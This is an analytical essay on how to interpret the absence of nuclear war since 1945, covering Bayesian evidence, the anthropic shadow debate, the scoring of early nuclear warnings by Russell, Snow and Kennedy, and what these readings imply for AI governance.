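No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people who call the early warnings a false alarm cite this as evidence. The well-known objection is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the peaceful years. Anyone who counts them is therefore certain to find that no such war took place, however likely it was, so the count proves nothing. *we live in the luckiest timeline*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this to the Cuban crisis and the false warning of 1983, and argues that the world would look the same whether humanity's luck had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

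### What 77 quiet years are worth

Setting the objection aside for now, we can treat the quiet years like any other evidence. Under Bayes's rule, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the probabilities of those years under each hypothesis. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, made a two-sided nuclear war possible. The table applies the hazard formula to the 77 years since then.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
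|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The record is nearly ten times as likely if the hazard was 0.1 per cent as it is if the hazard was 3 per cent. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 91 per cent confident of the lower one, and someone who first favoured the higher one by ten to one should now think them about equally likely.

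The years without nuclear war are much less useful for choosing between low estimates of the annual risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 per cent a year implies a 96 per cent chance of 77 years without nuclear war, and the nuclear experts' 0.24 per cent implies an 83 per cent chance. The record therefore favours the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.2 to one.

The result also depends on what one believed beforehand. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg first treats every annual chance of nuclear war from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Seventy years without one then lower the average estimate to about 1.4 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 0.07 and 4.1 per cent. But this starting point implies an average chance of 50 per cent a year, far higher than anyone seriously proposes.

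In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) starts instead with a 4 per cent yearly chance of a crisis like the Cuban one and a one-in-four chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, which gives a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. How far 62 years without nuclear war should lower that estimate depends on how sure one was of it. The estimate falls to about 0.64 per cent if one thought the hazard might be well above or below 1 per cent, but only to 0.99 per cent if one was nearly certain of the original figure.

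Dynomight illustrates this with two games of Russian roulette. In one, a player who survives can be sure that the revolver was empty. In the other, the players know that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, so surviving once gives them no reason to think the next shot is safer. The same conclusions hold if the players fire into the ground and go home when a gun goes off, because they depend on how much the players knew about the guns, not on whether they could have died.

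All these calculations assume that the hazard was the same throughout the period, so most of the evidence comes from the years after 1963. The chance that the Cuban crisis would end peacefully was 98 per cent if the risk of war was 2 per cent, and 67 per cent if the risk was Kennedy's figure of one in three. The peaceful outcome favours the lower figure by only about 1.5 to one, which is weak evidence about how dangerous the crisis was, even by ordinary reasoning.

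### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the objection its best-known form in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because no one would have survived them. The paper deals mainly with natural hazards, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from craters and layers of ash. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the absence of such craters therefore does not show that such asteroids are rare.

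Their simplest model involves a single giant volcanic eruption. Suppose a thousand planets each have an even chance of an eruption, and life survives one only one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on about 50 of the rest. If the inhabitants of these 550 planets pooled their geological records, they would find an eruption on only one planet in eleven. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

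The gap grows as the eruptions become deadlier. If an eruption always kills everyone, no inhabited planet has one in its past, however likely such eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom had already pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

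The 2010 paper did not try to correct estimates of the risk of nuclear war, and noted that the distant past offers little information about man-made dangers. Sandberg later tried to correct those estimates. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and from the most tense level it can fall into a nuclear war that leaves no observers. People in the surviving worlds look back on a history with more steps towards peace, and fewer towards crisis, than the true odds would produce. Their past looks more peaceful in deadlier versions of the model. Sandberg concludes that existing estimates of the risk of nuclear war may be too low.

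### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He imagines a planet with one inhabitant in each generation. Before each generation there is some chance of a giant eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life for good. Jack, who lives after a great many generations, counts the past eruptions and wants to know how likely one is. Thomas thinks Jack should trust the observed frequency, just as he would if he were estimating the bias of a coin from many flips. The argument has three steps:

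- The fact that life has survived so long is evidence that eruptions are rare.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency of eruptions understates the true rate.
- The two effects cancel, so the best estimate is close to the observed frequency.

A small example shows how they cancel. Suppose an eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of killing everyone, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. He compares the hypothesis that each generation has a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption with the hypothesis that the chance is 1 in 2.

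| What Jack learns | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |
| One eruption in 11, if eruptions were harmless | 39% | 0.54% | 72 to 1 for the low rate |

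If eruptions happened in half of all generations, survivors would typically find them in only one of every eleven past generations, which is the 5.5-fold gap that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But a planet with that many eruptions would hardly ever have survivors. Jack has to account for both facts, and doing so gives him the same odds as someone studying harmless eruptions.

The odds match because once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he can learn nothing more about their rate. Thomas illustrates this with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Each time the coin lands heads, his dog Gemma has a known chance of barking, but she never barks. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, her silence would suggest that there had been few heads. Since he has counted the heads, he can ignore her silence. In Jack's case, a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark.

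The anthropic shadow seems convincing partly because it resembles a familiar sampling problem. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned nothing about smaller fish, because they would have slipped through. Similarly, the argument goes, Jack has learned nothing about fatal eruptions, because he could not have found one in his past.

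Thomas replies that the example assumes, without saying so, that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If somebody had instead designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, Sarah still could not have caught a small fish, but the large holes would be good evidence that there were none. Jack's existence is like the specially designed net, because a person in his position is more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

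To test whether Jack's case is special because his life depended on the outcome, Thomas compares him with Jill, who lives on Mars and would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth. They know the same history, and their knowledge differs only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. So if Jill may conclude that eruptions are rare, Jack may too. By the same reasoning, a Londoner whom a nuclear war would have killed and a New Zealander who would probably have survived it should draw the same conclusion from the same 77 years.

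The same applies when the disaster always kills everyone. Someone who sees a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should conclude that its chance of landing heads is close to zero. The chance is probably not exactly zero, so the observed frequency is likely to be a slight underestimate, as it is for any event that has not happened yet. Similarly, 77 years without nuclear war are evidence that the hazard is low, but do not show that it is zero.

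The objection is sensible in some cases. Dynomight gives the example of a man who juggles chainsaws for a few months and announces that it is safe. His friend answers that if he had died, he would not be there to say so. The friend is right to reject the conclusion, because there were strong reasons to think juggling chainsaws was dangerous, and a few months without an accident are too little evidence to outweigh them. But those months are still some evidence of safety, and fifty years without an accident would be a great deal of evidence.

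### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence, and the disagreement might seem to leave room for the anthropic shadow. Under one of the two main rules, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if one possible history of the world had been chosen according to its probability, and they had then been chosen at random from the people in it. Under the other, the self-indication assumption, people reason as if they had been chosen from all the people in all the possible histories together. A history with twice as many people then gets twice the weight, so a person's own existence is evidence for a larger population.

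Jessica Taylor tested both rules on a simplified Cold War that has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, with the two equally likely to begin with. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live afterwards. The example also includes histories in which the Cold War never starts.

Before learning when they live, people using the self-sampling assumption give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent. Those using the self-indication assumption give it 43.6 per cent, because dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people. Both groups then learn that they live after a Cold War, which humanity had a 1 per cent chance of surviving on the dangerous hypothesis and a 90 per cent chance on the safer one. Under both assumptions, the odds become 90 to one against the dangerous hypothesis, a probability of 1.1 per cent. The results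 match because every history still possible has a population of two billion.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can disagree when the length of the future is uncertain. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a commenter called trammell supposes that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and considers someone alive in the second year. If the world can last only two years, both assumptions lower the probability that the risk is 1 in 2 from 50 to about 36 per cent. If it might last three, the self-indication assumption still gives about 36 per cent, but the self-sampling assumption gives about 40.

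The difference comes from the doomsday argument, according to which a person is less likely to be among the early people in a history if many more will live later. Under the self-sampling assumption, this counts against long futures, and so to some extent against low risks. But the argument concerns how many people will live later, and it would apply even if no one had ever faced danger in the past. In Trammell's example, surviving the first year still counts as evidence of safety under both rules.

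Restoring the full shadow would require picking a year first and then choosing among the possible worlds where someone was still alive that year. trammell doubts that anyone accepts this rule. Another participant in the discussion points to a possible defence, which assumes so many inhabited planets that some would survive even a very high risk. If people then compare themselves only with observers who have reached the same stage of history, they were certain to be among the survivors, so they learn nothing about the risk from surviving.

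The self-sampling assumption does not specify which observers belong in the comparison, so it allows us to exclude people who lived before the danger. But there seems to be no independent reason to exclude them, and anyone who did so consistently would also have to say that they would learn nothing about the risk from another thousand years without nuclear war.

### Whether a nuclear war would have left nobody to notice

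The objection applies poorly to nuclear war, even if the anthropic shadow is real. It requires a war that leaves no observers, and most possible nuclear wars would have left many. About a billion people survive even in Xia's worst famine scenario. Survivors of a war in 1962, and their grandchildren, would have known about it. If nuclear wars were common across the ways history might have gone, a large share of the people alive now in those histories would be living after one.

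The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes everything that defenders of the anthropic shadow need, and treats people today as picked at random from everyone alive at this date on a vast number of planets like Earth. The odds depend on how many people would be alive now if there had been a war.

| Present population after a war, compared with peace | Odds for a 0.1% hazard over a 3% hazard |
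|---|---|
| The same | 9.7 to 1 |
| Two-thirds | 6.9 to 1 |
| One-seventh | 2.3 to 1 |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 |

The years without nuclear war lose all their value as evidence only in the last case, where war means extinction. In Xia's worst case, roughly one-seventh of people survive, and after an early war the population would have had decades to recover.

Readers of the LessWrong essay raised the same difficulty. One argued that no nuclear incident of the Cold War could have killed more than a quarter of humanity, so the survivorship effect was negligible. That figure is probably too low for a large war if famine followed. The essayist replied that a war would still reduce the number of observers in proportion to the deaths. This is true if one accepts the anthropic shadow, but it supports a much weaker claim than the essay's original claim that people can draw "basically zero insight" from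 having survived.

The 2014 essay *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* argues that if people find themselves in a world without a third world war because such a war would have left fewer observers, they also need to explain why their world had the first two.

The essay also argues that the existence of observers cannot explain the peace. King George VI had five siblings, and nobody could know this if he had had six, but that does not explain why he had five. Similarly, a historian who asks why there was no nuclear war wants to know how leaders, weapons and accidents affected events, which the historian's own survival does not explain.

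### Which close calls people hear about

Ordinary survivorship bias is a separate problem, which arises when people study only the cases that survived and treat them as typical. Sandberg recounts how the statistician Abraham Wald used the bullet holes in returning aircraft to work out where to add armour during the Second World War. Wald recommended armouring the places where these planes had no holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

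Thomas notes that Ord describes the anthropic shadow as a form of survivorship bias, and uses an example to show how the two differ. In it, David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because David chose people who had lived to 100. If he had randomly chosen ten young people on the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Nobody selected the Cold War for its peaceful ending the way David selected people for their age. It was the only cold war, and people were watching it before they knew how it would end.

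The list of close calls is more vulnerable, because people select what goes on it. Someone has to record an incident, a government has to release the record, and a writer has to find the story worth telling. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, another online essay, notes that the known cases may not be representative. Writers prefer dramatic incidents, so the average known case was probably more dangerous than the average unknown one. Governments keep some serious incidents secret, so the list is probably also too short. When someone multiplies the number of close calls by their average danger, the first error raises the result and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The count of years without nuclear war does not have this problem, since no government could keep such a war secret.

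Experience in other industries suggests that a long list of close calls without a war is not so lucky that it needs a special explanation. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* cites estimates of 50 to about 3,000 near misses per accident, depending on the industry and on what counts as a near miss. Even if one close call in a hundred led to war, the 37 episodes that Tertrais reviewed would probably have passed without one.

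*less hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, also takes the record as a sign that each further step towards war is unlikely, but still finds the number of incidents worrying. The industrial ratios of near misses to accidents are only a rough guide, because factories and transport companies have had enough accidents to calculate them, whereas for nuclear war there are only near misses to count.

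## How to score a warning when the disaster does not come

The years without nuclear war are strong evidence against forecasts that war was sure to come, but they do little to show which of the low estimates of the danger was more accurate. Several of the people who warned of nuclear war were sure it was coming, and some set a deadline. A fair score depends on what each person predicted, how confidently, on what condition, and whether that condition held.

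### Scoring rules

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If *f* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (*f* − *x*)². A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

Suppose that in 1950 a pessimist put the chance of nuclear war by 2000 at 95 per cent and a moderate put it at 20 per cent. No nuclear war came, so the pessimist's squared error is 0.95², or 0.90, and the moderate's is 0.04. The pessimist had given this outcome a 5 per cent chance and the moderate had given it 80 per cent, so it favours the moderate by 16 to 1. An optimist who put the chance of war at 5 per cent would have given this outcome a 95 per cent chance, so it favours the optimist over the moderate by only about 1.2 to 1.

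The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, and the difference between two forecasters' scores depends on the ratio of those probabilities.

| Chance given to the disaster | Brier score if it does not come | Brier score if it comes | Log score if it does not come | Log score if it comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
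| 95% | 0.90 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

If the disaster comes, the Brier score gives almost the same penalty to someone who put its probability at 1 in 100 as to someone who put it at 1 in 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, the second person's penalty is twice the first's. For this reason, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

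Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes that the risk is 20 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.16 by saying so, but a worse 0.72 by saying 95 per cent to frighten people into acting. No scoring rule measures what campaigners such as Rabinowitch, who defended "scare propaganda", were trying to achieve.

### Russell's three possibilities

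In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", Russell predicted that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs, one of three possibilities will have been realised". The possibilities were the end of human life, a population collapse after which the survivors reverted to barbarism, and the unification of the world under a single government that held all the major weapons.

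None of Russell's three outcomes happened. He had ruled out rival states keeping their nuclear weapons for fifty years without a catastrophic war, but they did so. He was not predicting a nuclear war, since he left room for world government. He gave no probability, but if "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" means 95 per cent confidence, his Brier score is 0.90.

Russell's exception for unforeseeable events could excuse almost any failure, because he did not say what would count as unforeseeable. UnHerd (2021) asks whether it was unforeseeable in 1950 that people might muddle through. It was foreseeable, because Urey and some American strategists had already argued that fear of retaliation could prevent a war.

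In *The Last Essay* (1967), Russell called it "practically certain that the next serious war will exterminate the human race". No such war has come, so we can judge this forecast only by the evidence about fallout and famine, which suggests that he was much too confident. But he also thought there would be grounds for hope if peace lasted another ten years, which it did.

### Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow's prediction is the hardest of these forecasts to score. In his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he gave scientists a choice between two futures. In one, governments took some risk and accepted some restriction of nuclear arms, beginning with a test ban. In the other, they reached no agreement on tests, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined in. China and several other states would then have a stock of bombs within six years, and Snow called it a certainty that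 "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off".

Snow's forecast first assumed that there would be no agreement on nuclear tests, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 broke that condition. On a strict reading, the treaty voided the forecast, which then counts as neither right nor wrong. But both superpowers went on testing underground and adding to their stockpiles, and China tested a bomb in 1964. On a looser reading, the future Snow feared could be said to have arrived in every respect except the treaty.

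Snow argued that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". The numbers of weapons and of states that had them both rose after 1963, so by his own argument the danger should have grown. Yet no nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war between his forecast and the end of 1970, and none has since. The treaty is therefore a poor excuse for the forecast, which should be scored as a failure.

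Snow's forecast was bolder than Russell's. If "certainty" means 95 per cent, Snow's ten-year deadline implies a 26 per cent chance of an explosion every year (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Russell's forecast, at the same confidence, implies about a 6 per cent chance each year that one of his three possibilities would happen. Snow's "statistical truth" was sound as a claim about the very long run, but it gave him no reason to choose ten years.

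Someone might still dispute what "going off" means. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, ordinary explosives in some of their hydrogen bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, though there was no nuclear explosion. To prevent such arguments, Tetlock and his co-authors apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires a question to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

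### Kennedy's count of nuclear powers

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban. Kennedy replied that he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful, there may be ...", and that by 1975 there might be 15 or 20 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also saw "the possibility" that a president in the 1970s would face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

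*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reports Kennedy's warning as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but his figures included the four that already existed. They were still much too high as a forecast. There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, and six or seven in 1975.

Kennedy said "may" and "possibility" rather than forecasting what would happen, so his warning was not wrong just because the disaster never came. His Brier score would be 0.04 if he privately meant a one-in-five chance and 0.90 if he meant that it was nearly certain. Nobody can tell from his words which he meant, so nobody can score the warning.

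A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more specific forecast. According to Yusuf, McNamara thought at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel did so within the decade. India tested a device about a year after it ended, and South Africa built its bombs later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

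McNamara also rated how much each country wanted the bomb. He put China's motivation at "high", Israel's at "moderate to high" and West Germany's at "moderate", and considered it low or unclear in the other five. Only China and Israel, which he had rated highest, met his deadline, so his judgements of motive were more useful than his list.

Yusuf finds that forecasters of the time were usually too pessimistic, partly because most of them asked which countries could build a bomb and not which ones wanted to. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But in a survey published two years later, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged that Canada had been able to make them since 1957 and was hostile to the idea.

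Beaton and Maddox were right to expect that incentives could keep many capable countries from building the bomb. But after the Chinese test, Beaton warned that 32 countries might have it by 1995. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that this happened because American experts and officials shared a single picture of the nuclear past and future, which governed what they noticed. If so, their agreement added little to the evidence.

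### *One World or None* after sixty years

The technical predictions in the 1946 book have held up best. In his 2007 review for the Federation of American Scientists, Ivan Oelrich credits Ridenour with predicting cruise missiles. He also thinks Gale Young's principles for the future of nuclear power are still sound, though Young, writing when the world had four reactors, could offer few specifics.

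The book's best-defined forecast was Seitz and Bethe's five-year estimate, which the Soviet test of August 1949 confirmed. Five days before that test, according to Yusuf, American intelligence agencies were still circulating a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Snow may have had such mistakes in mind when he told his audience that even the best-informed experts always overestimate how long other countries will take, but after 1949 forecasters usually underestimated it.

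Oelrich thinks less of the political forecasts and proposals. He calls Szilard's plan for scientists to monitor armaments naive, and thinks world government is neither necessary for controlling nuclear dangers nor desirable. The title *One World or None* sets no deadline, so a supporter can always reply that "none" may still come. But because no outcome could prove such a forecast wrong, it deserves no credit for not having failed yet.

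A warning's score also depends on when it is judged. The authors expected a world of shifting alliances, which was a poor description of the Cold War, but by 2007 Oelrich thought the real world was coming to resemble it. They would deserve more credit if they had said this might take sixty years. They also expected countries in such a world to be much more likely to use their nuclear weapons, but so far none has done so.

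### When a forecast prevents what it predicts

A self-defeating prediction is a forecast that helps to prevent what it predicts. If a doctor tells a patient that he will die within five years unless he stops drinking, and he stops and lives, the doctor was not wrong. But anyone whose disaster fails to arrive can claim to have prevented it. The defence deserves belief only to the extent that it meets four tests:

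- The forecaster said beforehand what would prevent the outcome.
- Records from the time show that people with power acted because of the forecast.
- What they did was capable of making the difference.
- Where nobody took that action, or it failed, the predicted outcome tended to follow.

Russell's 1950 forecast clearly fails, because the only escape he named was world government, and the disaster did not come even though nobody created one. Snow named a test agreement in advance as a way out, and governments reached one, but it did not reduce the number of bombs that might go off.

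The forecast that nuclear weapons would spread has a better claim to credit. In *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) studies what American officials did after China's nuclear test in October 1964. He shows that before the test they were willing to let some friendly countries have the bomb. In September 1961 a State Department memorandum even recommended helping India to test one before China did.

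After the test, officials feared that each new nuclear power would prompt its neighbours to follow. A government Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding the spread of nuclear weapons". McNamara argued that a policy of letting some allies have the bomb would be impossible to control. In June 1965, President Lyndon Johnson ordered a programme to stop the spread, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

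The results fit the theory fairly well. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), Miller says India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards the bomb after the Chinese test. American efforts were important in stopping Japan, Taiwan and Australia, but failed to stop India.

Miller acknowledges that officials who already wanted a stricter policy may have used the fear of a chain reaction to argue for it. The Chinese test seems to have alarmed these officials more than any forecast had, since Kennedy's warning was already a year and a half old. There is also evidence against the chain reaction itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Israel's rivals did not follow it in acquiring nuclear weapons. It warns that calling the spread unavoidable could encourage countries to join in, making the prediction self-fulfilling.

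Even if the defence is right, it explains only part of Kennedy's error. Adding Japan, Taiwan and Australia to the six or seven nuclear powers of 1975 makes nine or ten. Sweden and South Korea, which also began weapons programmes and gave them up, would bring the total to eleven or twelve, still short of the 15 or 20 that Kennedy had feared by then. A defender could answer that each extra nuclear power would have provoked others. But Beaton and Maddox's survey found little desire for a national bomb in Canada, Italy or Japan six years before the treaty, so some of the countries that forecasters worried about did not need to be persuaded against building one.

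### What a 25-year test found

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 candidate nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 had studied nuclear weapons professionally, and the rest were well-educated non-specialists. By 2022 India, Pakistan and North Korea had done both.

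Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists did better than the non-specialists. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the events that happened and 9 per cent to those that did not, compared with 52 and 13 per cent for the non-specialists. The specialists' average Brier score was also better, at 0.034 against 0.057 for the non-specialists and about 0.07 for a formula that was given the number of countries that would get the bomb but not which ones.

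Specialists exaggerated the danger less than non-specialists did, although the researchers had expected them to exaggerate it because that makes their work look important. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to get the bomb, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. One specialist explained in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and picked out South Asia and North Korea. Most forecasters in the early 1960s had not paid that kind of attention to motive.

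This evidence is encouraging but limited. People had about a minute for each country, the samples were small, and the researchers chose a subject that changes slowly. On a second subject, changes to national borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists' average was 11 per cent and the non-specialists' was 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better score, but this outcome was only about 1.1 times as likely under their average as under the non-specialists'. If a nuclear war had come in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse. Both groups put the chance over the full century at about 40 per cent, and nobody can finally score that estimate until 2097.

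### Warnings and forecasts

A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, while a warning is advice to act. The advice can be right even if the disaster probably won't happen. Suppose a disaster would cause 100 units of harm, its chance is 10 per cent, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents 5 units of harm on average, so it is worth taking if it causes 3 units itself. Nine times out of ten, the disaster would not have come even without the precaution, and people who took it will look foolish to anyone who judges by results.

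A single warning of a 10 per cent risk is almost impossible to refute, but a long series of them can be checked against what happens. If someone gives ten separate warnings of this kind and the estimates are accurate, there is a 35 per cent chance of seeing no disaster at all. After thirty, the chance is only 4 per cent, so if no disaster has occurred, listeners should suspect that the estimates are too high. The forecasts of the early nuclear age were not a series of this kind, because they mostly concerned the same danger.

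Exaggerating a risk does little harm when the remedy involves only a small loss. A precaution that involves a loss of 3 units is worth taking whether the risk is 10 or 95 per cent. Exaggeration matters a great deal when the remedy involves a large loss. A remedy that removed the whole risk but involved a loss of 30 units would be well worth adopting at 95 per cent and a serious mistake at 10. Russell's 1945 proposal to threaten the Soviet Union with war was a remedy that would involve a large loss.

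Inflated warnings can also add to the danger. In December 1957 American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. Yusuf concludes that such estimates encouraged arms control but also gave American officials a reason to build an arsenal much larger than deterrence required.

Snow's audience had to compare two risks, although he told them that "between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate". A test ban would probably still have been the better choice because its drawbacks were small, and Snow could have made that case without saying that an explosion by 1970 was certain.

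## What each reading implies for artificial intelligence

Analysts have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one. People have used it to argue for both caution and speed. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next year a commission advising the US Congress recommended racing for advanced AI with a programme like the Manhattan Project. What nuclear history implies for AI depends on which reading of the early nuclear age is right, and on how far AI resembles the bomb.

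### How much to discount expert conviction

If the nuclear warnings were a false alarm, many able and well-informed people wrongly believed that their generation would decide humanity's future. Some AI researchers now hold a similar belief. In AI Futures' *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and colleagues write that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that this "could easily get us all killed".

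Suppose our starting estimate of how often such convictions are right has the weight of *n* past cases. One more case in which the experts were wrong lowers that estimate by 1/(*n* + 1) of its value. If we start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the estimate has the weight of two cases, so it falls by a third, from 50 per cent to 33. If it has the weight of ten cases, it falls by only 9 per cent of its value.

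These figures assume that the alarm was certainly false. Someone who is only half sure of that, and ignores the case otherwise, should halve the discount. Someone who starts at 50 per cent, thinks an averted danger and a false alarm equally likely, and counts an averted danger as a success for the experts should apply no discount. Even the full one-third discount would only lower a 10 per cent estimate of disaster to about 7 per cent, which could still justify a large precaution.

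Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early attempt to control the bomb as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore prefer to learn from the many decisions people made during it. Those decisions suggest discounting AI researchers' political predictions more than their technical ones, since the physicists predicted weapons much better than they predicted governments. But AI researchers' technical warnings are also harder to check than the physicists' were. By 1945 people had seen what a bomb did to a city, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks from AI as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming".

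Experts may also have an interest in what they say. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on a book of that name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, describes Cold War experts who gained money and power while advising the government, campaigning publicly for arms control and working privately for weapons makers. An AI executive who warns of disaster may be advertising a powerful product, but may also be inviting regulation that the company would rather avoid. Since these interests could lead an executive to overstate or understate the danger, they are a better reason to look for evidence that outsiders can check than to assume the warnings are exaggerated.

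Exaggerating the danger of AI could do harm. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, argues that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. Such thinking can lead to errors like the inflated American forecasts of Soviet missiles in 1957.

### How short the opening was in 1946

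If people averted a real danger, early warnings and new institutions can work, and it may be worth starting both before AI causes a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe find that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both conditions held after Hiroshima. The war had made people receptive to radical ideas, the United States was already helping to set up new international bodies, and the atomic scientists campaigned for controls on nuclear technology.

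The scientists' influence had limits. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Oppenheimer helped design the American plan, but he made such a poor impression on Truman that the president kept him away from policy and later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

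The American government lost hope of an agreement on international control of atomic energy within about a year of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the American proposal, the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the plan asked the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages immediately, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the quick loss of hope is weak evidence that governments must act on AI at once.

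Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a more accommodating Soviet leader, less rivalry in Europe and Asia, or two sides of equal strength. If they are right, faster diplomacy may not have been able to produce an agreement in 1946. For AI, this suggests that governments would gain more by reducing whatever makes an agreement unattractive to a rival than by hurrying to propose one.

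The timing of later agreements supports this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

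Waiting for such a balance could be a serious mistake with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, so a rival can match the leader's deterrent without matching its arsenal. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. If the leader's advantage kept growing, the two sides might never become equal enough to bargain.

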